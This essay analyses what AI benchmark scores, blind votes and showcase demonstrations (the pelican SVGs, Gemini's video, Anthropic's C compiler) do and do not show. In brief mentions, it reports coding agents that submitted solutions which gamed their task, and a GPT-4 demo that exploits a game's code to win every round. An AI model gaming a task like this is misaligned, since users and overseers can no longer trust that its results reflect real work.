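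A benchmark can be useful to researchers even if it is poor evidence of whether a system can do a job. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* argues that a benchmark can guide progress without certifying that a system is ready for use, and that critics and defenders of benchmarks often have different uses in mind. To guide progress, a test only has to give better models higher scores most of the time. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues objected to a more ambitious use, in which researchers treat a few influential benchmarks as milestones on the way to general-purpose AI.

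### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how well benchmark designers support their claims. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers, published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, for mentions of both benchmarks and language models. They used an AI model to narrow the 2,189 matches to 522. A team of 29 experts then kept the 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and recorded how each paper defined what it was trying to measure, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its conclusions.

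Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only artificial ones. Most benchmarks (81.3%) scored answers at least partly by exact matching. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. About half (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

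The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out many of the agent benchmarks and private tests that companies now quote. The experts' judgements were only moderately consistent. On 46 papers that two people reviewed, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A test may also be valid even if the paper describing it offers no evidence of validity.

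### Leaked items and training for the test

Many benchmarks are public, and language models learn from text on the web. If a model has memorized a share m of the items and can solve a share p of the others, its score is

m + (1 − m)p

A model that has memorized 30% of a test's questions and can solve half of the rest scores 65%, but it would score 50% on new questions of the same difficulty. Testers look for such drops, but a drop is good evidence of leakage only if the new questions are equally hard. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, concludes that benchmark scores remain useful evidence if readers allow for leakage and the other weaknesses of tests.

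Models are especially likely to have seen material from SWE-bench Verified in training. According to Epoch AI, its 500 items are real bug fixes, most of them simple, from twelve popular Python projects. The projects had already added these fixes to their public code. Even a model that has never seen a particular fix may know from training how these projects organize their files, knowledge that doesn't help it with a company's private code.

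Developers can also raise a score without any leak by training a model on many tasks of the same form. This is easiest in programming and mathematics. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) compares training for a benchmark to cramming. It concludes that scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose simply because models got better at the kinds of questions on the exam.

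This is probably too strong, because models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks and found a typical correlation of about 0.7 to 0.8, whether or not the two belonged to the same category. Preparing a model for a single benchmark would not produce that pattern. But newer models trained with more computing power do better on almost everything, which raises all the correlations, and a company can prepare for many benchmarks at once.

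High correlations between tests also make it hard to show that a test measures one particular skill. Psychologists want a test's scores to correlate strongly with scores on other tests of the same skill (convergent validity) and less strongly with scores on tests of different skills (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. If scores on a programming test correlate as strongly with scores on science tests as with scores on other programming tests, they may mostly reflect general ability.

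### Why exams made for people can mislead

The University of Sydney (2026) article uses the bar exam, which lawyers must pass to practise, as an example of a test that works for people. A student who does well will probably become a competent lawyer. The exam doesn't check whether candidates can remember what a client told them last week or notice that a document is missing. It doesn't need to, because nearly everyone who has learned enough law to pass can do these things.

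A model's result on a law exam is evidence of legal knowledge, but it doesn't establish that the model can do the rest of a lawyer's work. The assumption that the two go together comes from experience with people. A model may know more case law than any human candidate and still lose track of a matter that lasts for months.

Bean and colleagues give a smaller example. The AIME, a mathematics competition for school pupils, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A pupil who can solve these problems could also solve versions with larger numbers, given more time. Language models have often struggled with larger numbers, so their AIME scores would not predict how well they solve those versions.

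A test can still predict a model's performance elsewhere if the prediction is based on data about models. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that makes such predictions from a profile of each model's abilities, an approach like ADELE's. But success in a job is harder to predict than success on an unfamiliar task, because a job also depends on colleagues, changing instructions and unwritten standards.

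### Code that passes the tests but fails review

Automatic checks can be too strict or too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that some of SWE-bench Verified's tests reject working solutions because programmers on open-source projects write tests to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion that the model doesn't see.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures the opposite error. METR had four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, review 296 AI-written solutions to 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. Five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written the solutions, and all but 31 had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions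 that the projects had merged, and they didn't know who or what had written each solution.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions, even though all of them had once been good enough to merge. METR treated this as the best achievable result and divided the models' acceptance rates by it, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the models' automatic test scores (standard error 2.7 points). Roughly half of the solutions that had passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

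Some of the rejected solutions had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke code elsewhere in the project or did not fix the reported problem. The mix of reasons changed between models. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was only slightly above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but on many problems where the older model had failed the tests, Opus 4 produced working solutions with poor code quality. Neither the pass rate nor the acceptance rate would have shown this improvement clearly.

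METR also found that acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. This result is weak because it was not significant at the usual 5% level, and the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best when released.

The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because they could not revise their work after a review, as human programmers usually do. But it also favored them, because the maintainers ignored the usual requirement to supply new tests. METR thinks better prompts might solve many of the quality problems, and the study covers no models later than 2025. For the models it tested, a SWE-bench score of 60% did not mean that a project could accept 60% of the solutions as they were.

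In an earlier comparison, METR's own staff reviewed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions to 18 much larger tasks. The human solutions to these tasks changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the SWE-bench sample. The reviewers judged each contribution as a whole, including its documentation and readability, which METR called holistic marking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but the reviewers found none of its solutions ready to merge.

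Such results make another METR finding less surprising. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models could already complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own.

### Tests built from paid work

Two benchmarks from the autumn of 2025 use paid work and human judges instead of artificial tasks and automatic checks. OpenAI's GDPval uses tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations drew from their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same field compare a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. Reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's version as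 at least as good as the freelancer's.

In the first GDPval results, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied in just under 48% of the comparisons. In the first Remote Labor Index results, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. Models have improved greatly since then, so neither number describes current systems, but the contrast shows how much the meaning of "real work" can vary between tests.

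GDPval's tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, and most result in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Many of the freelance projects involve architecture, animation, video or game design, where an agent has to use specialist software and check its work visually. The freelance projects also take people longer, and half require more than 11 hours. A client needs every part to be usable, so all-or-nothing scoring keeps the results low, as in the earlier ten-step example.

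The judges also answer different questions. GDPval's judges decide whether a model's product is better than a human's, which might be mediocre, so a win doesn't show that a client could have used the model's version without changes. The win rate also doesn't show how serious the model's mistakes were in the comparisons it lost. The Remote Labor Index, by contrast, gives no credit for a draft that a freelancer could finish in an hour, so AI could score low and still save people a lot of time.

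Still, neither benchmark tests whether a model can find out what a client wants or revise its work after criticism. METR suspects that its findings about code review also apply to GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval in which an AI model judges the work.

### OpenAI's records of its own research tasks

Companies can record what happens when staff give AI agents real tasks, rather than design a test. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that AI companies track things like how researchers spend their time, because benchmarks focus on software engineering and leave out much of research, including choosing ideas.

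OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides data of this kind, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. The same agents would succeed on about 66% of a team's requests if three-quarters were for monitoring and the rest for serving code, but on about 39% if the proportions were reversed.

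Agents can still be useful when their rate of unaided success is low. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, which covers an earlier report from OpenAI, says that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Counting only unaided successes would leave out all of those tasks.

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise since March does not measure model improvement alone. Such a change could make the improvement look smaller or larger than it was. Suppose agents' success rate rises from 60% to 80% on routine tasks and from 10% to 30% on hard ones. If researchers respond by cutting routine tasks from 80% to 40% of their requests, the overall success rate stays at 50%. If they instead learn to avoid tasks that agents do badly, the overall rate rises even without better models.

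There is evidence that people are giving AI more ambitious tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

### Naam's comparison with time horizons

The writer Ramez Naam argues that such data contradict the long time horizons that researchers estimate from benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style horizons at 80% success and compared them with horizons based on internal data from OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those based on Google's.

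Naam also estimated that the best models had a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply company horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam blames the gap on the choice of benchmark tasks, which favours work that a machine can mark as right or wrong over the messier work that people do.

OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check. The middle of the two-to-four-hour band is about 2.8 hours on a logarithmic scale, and the middle of the four-to-eight-hour band is about 5.7 hours. Drawing METR's S-shaped curve through the two success rates for each month gives these horizons:

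| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes, although estimating it requires extending the curve far below the two-hour tasks. The 50% horizon grew much faster, doubling about every five months. Naam's conclusion that real-world horizons are growing slowly therefore depends largely on measuring them at 80% success.

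Critics have replied that some tasks staff hand over are impossible, because a request may be unclear or need data that the agent can't reach. Test designers try to remove such tasks, but they remain in a company's records, and they affect the 80% horizon far more than the 50% one. The model in the earlier example had a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. If 15% of tasks at every length are impossible, it has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon falls to 5 minutes, while its 50% horizon falls only to 79 minutes. If 19% are impossible, its 80% horizon falls to 46 seconds. At 20% or more, no model could reach 80% on tasks of any length.

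Impossible tasks could thus produce a gap as large as Naam's, and they would also explain why the 80% horizon barely grew while the 50% horizon more than doubled. This remains a possibility, because nobody has published the share of such tasks at OpenAI or Google. People also fell short of an 80% standard in METR's study, where maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions.

Another objection concerns the use of the Epoch Capabilities Index in place of METR's own measurements. Naam's 26.7 hours is a horizon at 80% success, whereas METR's November estimate of up to 27 hours is at 50%. If the curve has the same slope as in the example, METR's figure corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours. That is 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, whereas Naam's figure is 133 times. The choice of index can therefore explain much of the largest ratios, but a gap of about 30 times remains. Critics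 have also suggested that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be far ahead of the other two companies. This could affect comparisons with the best model of the day, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each model with itself.

Differences in how the human times were measured may explain more of the gap. METR timed people who were new to a project, who can take 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI estimated times for a researcher who already knows the code, a task it lists at 12 minutes could count as 1 to 3.6 hours on METR's scale. A 33-fold gap would then shrink to between twofold and sevenfold. The ordinary timing errors that ErnestScribbler examined are too small to explain a gap this large.

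Naam's comparison is good evidence that a manager can't assume a model will handle unsupervised tasks as long as its benchmark horizon. It is weaker evidence that the models lack the abilities METR measured, because the company figures also reflect unclear requests, missing access and a different way of estimating human time.

### Measuring how much faster people work

A controlled experiment avoids the problem of changing tasks by giving everyone the same one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

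This number has a more direct practical meaning than a gap in benchmark scores, because it reflects what people achieved with each model in a given amount of their own time. But it comes from one task whose result a computer can measure, and it only compares two AI models. It doesn't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI, or whether Fable 5 would save as much time on a task with a less obvious goal.

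## Giving successive models the same prompt

METR's experiment expressed the difference between two models as a single number. A side-by-side comparison instead shows the outputs of two or more models for the same prompt. In 2025 OpenAI published a page of 14 prompts, each with answers from five of its models. One prompt asks for a story in 50 words about a toaster that becomes sentient:

| Model | What it wrote | Words |
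|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | Repetitive sentences about whether an idea can kill something | 40 |
| GPT-2 (2019) | Three instructions for other writing assignments | 38 |
| text-davinci-001 (2021) | A toaster loves a voice, then hears that a newer model will replace it; the text stops in mid-sentence | 84 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | A toaster wakes up and makes friends through pictures on toast | 50 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | A toaster refuses to burn bread and dreams of life beyond kitchens | 49 |

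A percentage score would not show most of this. If a benchmark required exactly 50 words, only GPT-4 would pass, and GPT-5's near miss would count the same as GPT-1's rambling. If a program only checked for 50 words or fewer, text-davinci-001, the first of the five to tell a story, would be the only model to fail.

The answers also show what kind of mistake each model made and the order in which the mistakes disappeared. In this example, the models could tell the requested story before they could keep it to the requested length. GPT-2 made its mistake because OpenAI had trained it and GPT-1 only to continue text, and one writing assignment is a plausible continuation of another. OpenAI trained the later three models to follow instructions as well, so the change between 2019 and 2021 came partly from training models for a different use.

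### Faces, unicorns and pelicans

A well-known series of computer-generated faces has one picture for each year from 2014 to 2018. The first is a small, blurred grey image, and the last is a sharp colour portrait that could pass for a photograph. The programs that made them took no written prompt, and they learned from different collections of photographs, so both better data and better methods contributed to the improvement. One face per program also doesn't show how often the program produced distorted faces.

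In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Microsoft researchers asked GPT-4 three times over about a month to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams. They used the same prompt each time, and the drawings became more elaborate as OpenAI continued to refine the model. To draw in TikZ, a model has to work out in text where each shape belongs. The researchers also deleted the horn from the code and asked GPT-4 to put it back, which tested whether the model could relate the code to the parts of the animal. *Controllable Text-to-Image Generation with GPT-4* (2023) compared TikZ sketches by several models and found that GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT tended to leave out objects or draw them with too little detail.

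AI Digest's *How fast is AI improving?* (2023), an interactive explainer, shows how GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer the same question and marks each answer correct or incorrect. Only GPT-4 answers the opening example correctly. It also gives rough training costs, from $4,600 for GPT-2 to $50 million for GPT-4. Another demonstration shows GPT-4 using a command line to download the code of a rock-paper-scissors game, find a weakness and win every round. AI Digest warns that such agents were unreliable and says "we cherry-picked the above demonstration as an example of a success". The demonstration is therefore evidence that GPT-4 could sometimes do this, but not that it usually did.

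The longest-running series began in October 2024, when the programmer and blogger Simon Willison first asked a model to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". SVG is a text format that describes pictures as shapes and coordinates. In *2025* (2025), his review of the year, Willison explained that both pelicans and bicycles are hard to draw, that pelicans are the wrong shape for cycling, and that training data probably contained few such pictures. The test began as a joke, but better models drew better pelicans, for reasons Willison couldn't explain.

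At the end of 2025 Willison still thought even the best models' pelicans "suck". The favourite, by GPT-5, had a well-shaped bicycle with spokes and a bird whose long legs stretched to the pedals. In November 2026 Willison (2026) tried Claude Fable 5.2 at five effort settings. The best picture had a good bicycle frame, a leg on each side of it and a nice pouch. Its remaining faults were a slight gap between pouch and beak and "weird little fingers on the handlebars".

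### When the answers start to look alike

A prompt can saturate like a benchmark. In October 2026 Willison tested Mistral Large 4, which scored 38 on Artificial Analysis' index, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55. The 17-point difference barely showed in their pelicans. Willison called the first "good" and the second "pretty solid", and found almost the same fault in both. Mistral's model had drawn both pedals in front of the bicycle's frame, and Kimi had drawn both legs on one side of it.

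Willison (2026) had already written in July, in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*, that the link between pelicans and overall quality was "mostly severed", because GLM-5.2 drew better pelicans than GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 but wasn't as good a model as Fable. The prompt also doesn't test reliable tool use over a long conversation, which Willison considers the most important ability in current models. Willison still finds it useful for comparing releases in one model family and for estimating the cost of a simple task. For Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, Willison added a harder request, an animation of a giant robot stomping around New York on real map data.

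Expert work can also be hard to compare because most viewers can't see the mistakes. Two long proofs may look equally convincing to someone who can't find the faulty step in one of them. First Proof needed thirty experts to judge its systems' answers, and most people who see two such answers online don't have that help.

Small improvements spread over many topics are also hard to show with examples. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, took part in a hackathon to find prompts on which GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5. Kowatek's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an “odd” model, question its price* quotes his recollection that such prompts existed but clear examples were hard to find. He recalled that everything was slightly better, including word choice, analogies and knowledge of rare subjects.

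Suppose an old model answers 90% of factual questions correctly and a new one 92%, and their mistakes are independent. On a random question, there is a 9.2% chance that only the new model is right and a 7.2% chance that only the old one is. The other 83.6% of the time, both are right or both are wrong. A benchmark with enough questions would detect the improvement, but a few examples probably wouldn't, and someone who searched for examples could make either model look better.

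### Training for a famous prompt

Once a prompt is famous, companies have a reason to train for it. Google and OpenAI know about the pelican. It appeared briefly in a Google keynote in May 2025, and OpenAI filmed Willison talking about it for a GPT-5 launch video. In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) tested whether companies had trained for it. Castillo combined eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts, including a pelican on a bicycle. Seven models each drew every combination three times, producing 1,008 pictures. An AI judge rated every picture from 1 to 5 for the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the scene.

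Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and pelicans on bicycles 42nd of the 48 combinations. These low rankings don't rule out special training, because a pelican on a bicycle may be hard to draw. Castillo therefore estimated how much better each company's model drew pelicans on bicycles than expected from its other drawings of pelicans and bicycles, and compared that with the average across companies. The largest advantage was 0.35 points, for GLM-5.2, and none was statistically significant. Of 21 tests for special treatment of pelicans, bicycles or the two together, one was significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce.

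All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, as did 78% of all pelicans and 81% of all animals on bicycles, probably because pelicans and bicycles are easiest to draw from the side. The shared direction is therefore only weak evidence that the models had memorized a picture.

The test could have missed a modest boost, since its margins of error averaged about 0.6 points either way. Castillo also relied on a single AI judge and didn't check whether it would give the same ratings twice. The experiment is good evidence against heavy training on this one prompt. It can't detect whether a company trained its model to draw SVGs in general, because that would raise the scores for all 48 prompts. Willison reports that Google staff have invested in SVG specifically. Such training improves a model's drawing, but it also makes a good pelican drawing weaker evidence of any other ability.

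### Karpathy's poll on GPT-4.5

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which Karpathy said had used ten times as much pretraining computation as GPT-4. Karpathy posted five prompts chosen to test humour and creativity, each with one answer from the new model and one from an older one, and asked followers on X to vote for the better answer. Karpathy kept the models' identities hidden for eight hours. *GPT-4.5* (2025), an Investing.com article, gives the results:

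| Prompt | Votes for GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|
| A comic roast between the two models | 56% |
| A stand-up routine criticizing OpenAI | 43% |
| A new literary genre mixing cyberpunk, magic and ancient myth | 35% |
| A poem by a nostalgic, retired search engine | 35% |
| The to-do list of a black hole with impostor syndrome | 36% |

GPT-4.5 lost four of the five votes. The article calls the older model GPT-4, but Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, identifies it as GPT-4o, and Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* specifies the latest version of GPT-4o. The poll therefore can't show how much OpenAI's models had improved since the original GPT-4 of March 2023.

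Karpathy was surprised because he had found GPT-4.5 better in subtle ways such as tone and creativity. Some of the new model's supporters blamed the voters' taste. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On GPT-4.5*, agreed with the majority on four of the five prompts, but in three of those cases he found both answers bad and picked the less awful one. A commenter on the post said the most obvious feature of the pairs was their similarity. The commenter added that when GPT-3 and GPT-4 came out, people had easily found striking examples, and nobody had needed taste to appreciate them.

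Another commenter blamed the choice of baseline. OpenAI had released several improved models between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and each small improvement can look unimpressive even if the total improvement is large. A comparison with the 2023 model would have tested this, but the poll did not include one.

Karpathy's result also doesn't establish which model people generally preferred. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* reports that human testers chose GPT-4.5 over GPT-4o on 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% of queries in three categories. Karpathy's sample was very different, since his followers judged single answers to five creative prompts. The two results are compatible if GPT-4.5 was somewhat better on ordinary requests but worse at this kind of comic writing.

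### From votes to statistics

Blind voting quantifies people's impressions of two models' answers. An organizer hides the models' names, shows the answers in random order and records which one each judge prefers. If one model wins 60 of 100 independent votes, the 95% interval for its win rate is about 50% to 70%. With many models, the votes can be used to compute Elo-style ratings like Arena's.

Votes on the same pair of answers aren't independent evidence about the models, though. GPT-4.5's average share in Karpathy's five polls was 41%. If each poll had attracted 1,000 voters and an analyst treated all 5,000 votes as independent, the 95% interval would be about 40% to 42%. But there were only five prompts, and the shares varied widely between them. If these are a random sample of comic prompts, the interval is about 30% to 52%, which includes an even split. Adding prompts would narrow it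 much more than adding voters.

People may also vote for an answer because of its style. Asked what it would say to a future OpenAI model, GPT-4 gave a disclaimer about having no personal desires and then a numbered list of topics. GPT-5 answered in a chatty first person, as if writing to "a wiser sibling". Many readers will prefer GPT-5's answer, but the two differ mostly in style. People can even prefer the weakest model's answers. *GPT-1 was a comedic genius* often favours GPT-1's answers because they are unintentionally funny, although its attempt at a limerick about a dog is not a limerick.

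Style may have helped the older model in Karpathy's poll too. Interconnects suggests that GPT-4o's smaller size let OpenAI revise it faster and so train its responses better. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* reports that preferences were again divided when people compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o without seeing the names. The website used GPT-5 without its extended reasoning, so the votes did not measure its best work on hard problems.

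Analysts can partly correct for style by adding differences in length and formatting to the formula behind the ratings, as Arena does in its style-controlled rankings. Suppose a model wins 60% of votes, which is 0.41 in log-odds, and its longer answers add 0.50 to that figure. At equal length, its log-odds would be −0.09, or a win rate of 48%. The correction can go too far, because some answers are longer because they contain something useful.

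Karpathy published the answers as well as the vote counts, so critics could see that the pairs were similar and that both answers were often poor. The counts alone would have shown that GPT-4.5 lost four times out of five, but not whether the losing answer contained a false statement or just a weaker joke.

### A fair comparison

The faults in these examples suggest five rules:

1. Choose the prompts before seeing any answers, and publish all of them. A famous prompt should be one of many similar ones, as in Castillo's grid.
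2. Use equal settings, and test the version that people can actually use. Willison (2026) got a mangled bicycle from DeepSeek V4 Flash at its default effort and a much better one at high effort. In 2025 Meta's Llama 4 competed on LMArena, as Arena was then called, with a different model from the one Meta released.
3. Take several samples from each model, because the same prompt can produce a good answer once and a poor one the next time.
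4. Show the failures. At maximum effort Claude Fable 5.2 used 128,000 tokens, or pieces of text, on thinking about the pelican and returned no picture. Anyone who saw only the good picture from the next setting down would not know this.
5. Use judges who know the subject but not which model wrote which answer, and let them say that two answers are equally good or that both are bad.

Equal settings are hard to arrange because the "high" effort setting at one company may cost several times as much as at another. Testers can at least publish the cost and time of each answer, or repeat the comparison at equal cost.

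To apply the rules to the toaster story, a tester might compare GPT-4 and GPT-5 on 20 objects, including a toaster. Each model writes five 50-word stories per object, under the same instructions and output limit. Since GPT-4 has no extended reasoning, the tester uses GPT-5's lowest reasoning setting for the main comparison and reports results from its higher settings separately. A program counts the words in all 200 stories. Fiction editors then judge the stories in pairs without knowing which model wrote which, and the tester publishes every story, including any unfinished ones.

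Suppose GPT-5 writes exactly 50 words in 70 of its 100 stories and GPT-4 does so in 30, and the editors prefer GPT-5's stories for 12 objects and GPT-4's for eight. The word counts would be strong evidence that GPT-5 is better at keeping to a length, but the editors' preferences would be weak evidence about the quality of the writing, because the 95% interval for GPT-5's 60% share runs from about 39% to 81%.

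With those success rates, a comparison of one story from each model would have a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) of showing GPT-4 hitting the target and GPT-5 missing it. OpenAI's page shows that outcome, so its two stories don't show which model counts words better.

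## What success on one hard task shows

A showcase presents one striking task that an AI system completed (such as writing a compiler or settling a famous conjecture) rather than a comparison between models. A single genuine success shows that the system can do the task. Readers may also conclude that the system does it reliably, but one success is weak evidence of that, because the system may have failed many times first.

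Some readers need to know whether a model succeeds reliably, and others whether it can succeed at all. A company handing over its bookkeeping needs an agent that gets the books right nearly every month. An agency that defends computer networks has to worry about a model that breaks in once in 50 tries, because an attacker can often tolerate the 49 failures. AI Digest disclosed that it had cherry-picked its GPT-4 demonstration, so it was claiming only that such a success was possible.

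### How selection produces successes

Suppose a system succeeds at a task one time in ten, and each attempt is independent. The chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so a company that makes that many has an 88% chance of at least one success to publish. Choosing among tasks has the same effect. A company that tries 50 hard tasks, each with a 5% chance of success, has a 92% chance of succeeding at one or more.

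The value of a success as evidence depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a good system succeeds 90% of the time on each attempt and a poor one 10%. If a company promises to make one attempt and publish whatever happens, a success is nine times as likely with the good system. If it makes 20 attempts and publishes the best, the good system will almost certainly succeed at least once, but the poor one also has an 88% chance of doing so. Someone who sees only the published result can hardly tell which system produced it.

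A perfect record over a few attempts is weak evidence of a high success rate. One success in a single planned attempt supports, with 95% confidence, only a rate above 5%. Ten successes in ten attempts support a rate above about 74%, because a system with a true rate of 74% has about a 5% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. It takes 29 straight successes to support a rate above 90%, and 299 to support one above 99%.

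Real attempts at a task are often not independent. In METR's data, a model's repeated runs on one task usually all passed or all failed, so one success often predicts another on exactly the same task. A success is weaker evidence about a slightly different task, which is usually what a user has.

A low success rate also matters less if attempts are easy to check. If an attempt costs $1,000 and succeeds one time in ten, a success costs $10,000 on average. That may be a good price for a proof that a computer can check in minutes, but it is a poor deal if an expert has to spend a week checking each attempt.

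### Six facts to look for

A reader needs to know six things to judge a showcase:

1. The number of attempts, including trial runs and other tasks that the organizers tried and dropped.
2. The human help, both before and during the run. In one project that Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues describe in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, two coding agents had to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. On their own, both failed and submitted solutions that gamed the task. With human guidance, one of them succeeded.
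3. The cost in money, time and computing power.
4. Existing solutions that the system could have copied, either from the internet or from memory. An engineer at the internet company Cloudflare used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular web framework, for $1,100 and announced that the new version covered 94% of the original. Later analyses pointed out how much the work had relied on tests and software that people had already written.
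5. Who chose the task. A company can pick one that suits its model.
6. Who checked the result, and what standard they used.

### Google's Gemini video

In December 2023 Google released a video in which its new model, Gemini, seemed to chat with someone in real time about drawings, objects and hand movements. That conversation never took place, and Google told Bloomberg that it had given the model still frames from the footage along with written prompts. In a note under the video, Google said that it had cut the delays and shortened the answers, but it didn't say that the spoken exchange was a reconstruction.

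Google published the real prompts in a blog post alongside the video, and some set much easier tasks than the video showed. In the video, a hand makes the gestures for rock, paper and scissors one after another, and Gemini immediately names the game. According to the blog post, the model received all three pictures together, with a question about what the person was doing and a hint that it was a game. Recognizing a game from three chosen pictures and a hint is a real ability, but a different one from following live video and commenting unprompted.

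The main problem with this demonstration is human help. Google's staff chose the frames, wrote the hints and edited the answers, and the video hid most of this. Google also chose the tasks and was the only judge of the results. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's technical leaders, replied that the prompts and outputs were real and that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini could look like. The blog post is therefore evidence of what Gemini could do in 2023, while the video mainly shows a product that Google hoped to build.

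### Anthropic's C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* gives far more of the necessary facts. In it, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported in February 2026 that 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000. Their compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor. It also builds several large databases, passes 99% of most compiler test suites and runs the video game Doom.

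Carlini wrote none of the compiler but put most of the effort into the tests and the software around the agents. When new features kept breaking old ones, Carlini added automatic checks that blocked such changes. The agents later got stuck on the Linux kernel because all 16 kept finding the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with a new test program that used GCC, a compiler people have developed since the 1980s. The program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then worked, the fault was not in Claude's share of the files. If it failed, the program could narrow the search by compiling some of those files with GCC instead. Each agent could then work on a different bug. Because Carlini intervened in these ways, the word "Almost" in the title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C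 Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is accurate.

The tests also affect what the success shows about reliability. The project took nearly 2,000 agent sessions. If a mistake in any session had ruined the project, even a 99.9% success rate per session would have given it only a 14% chance of success (0.999²⁰⁰⁰). The agents succeeded because the tests exposed their mistakes and they could try again. This is strong evidence that they can recover from errors that a test detects, but much weaker evidence about work that lacks good tests.

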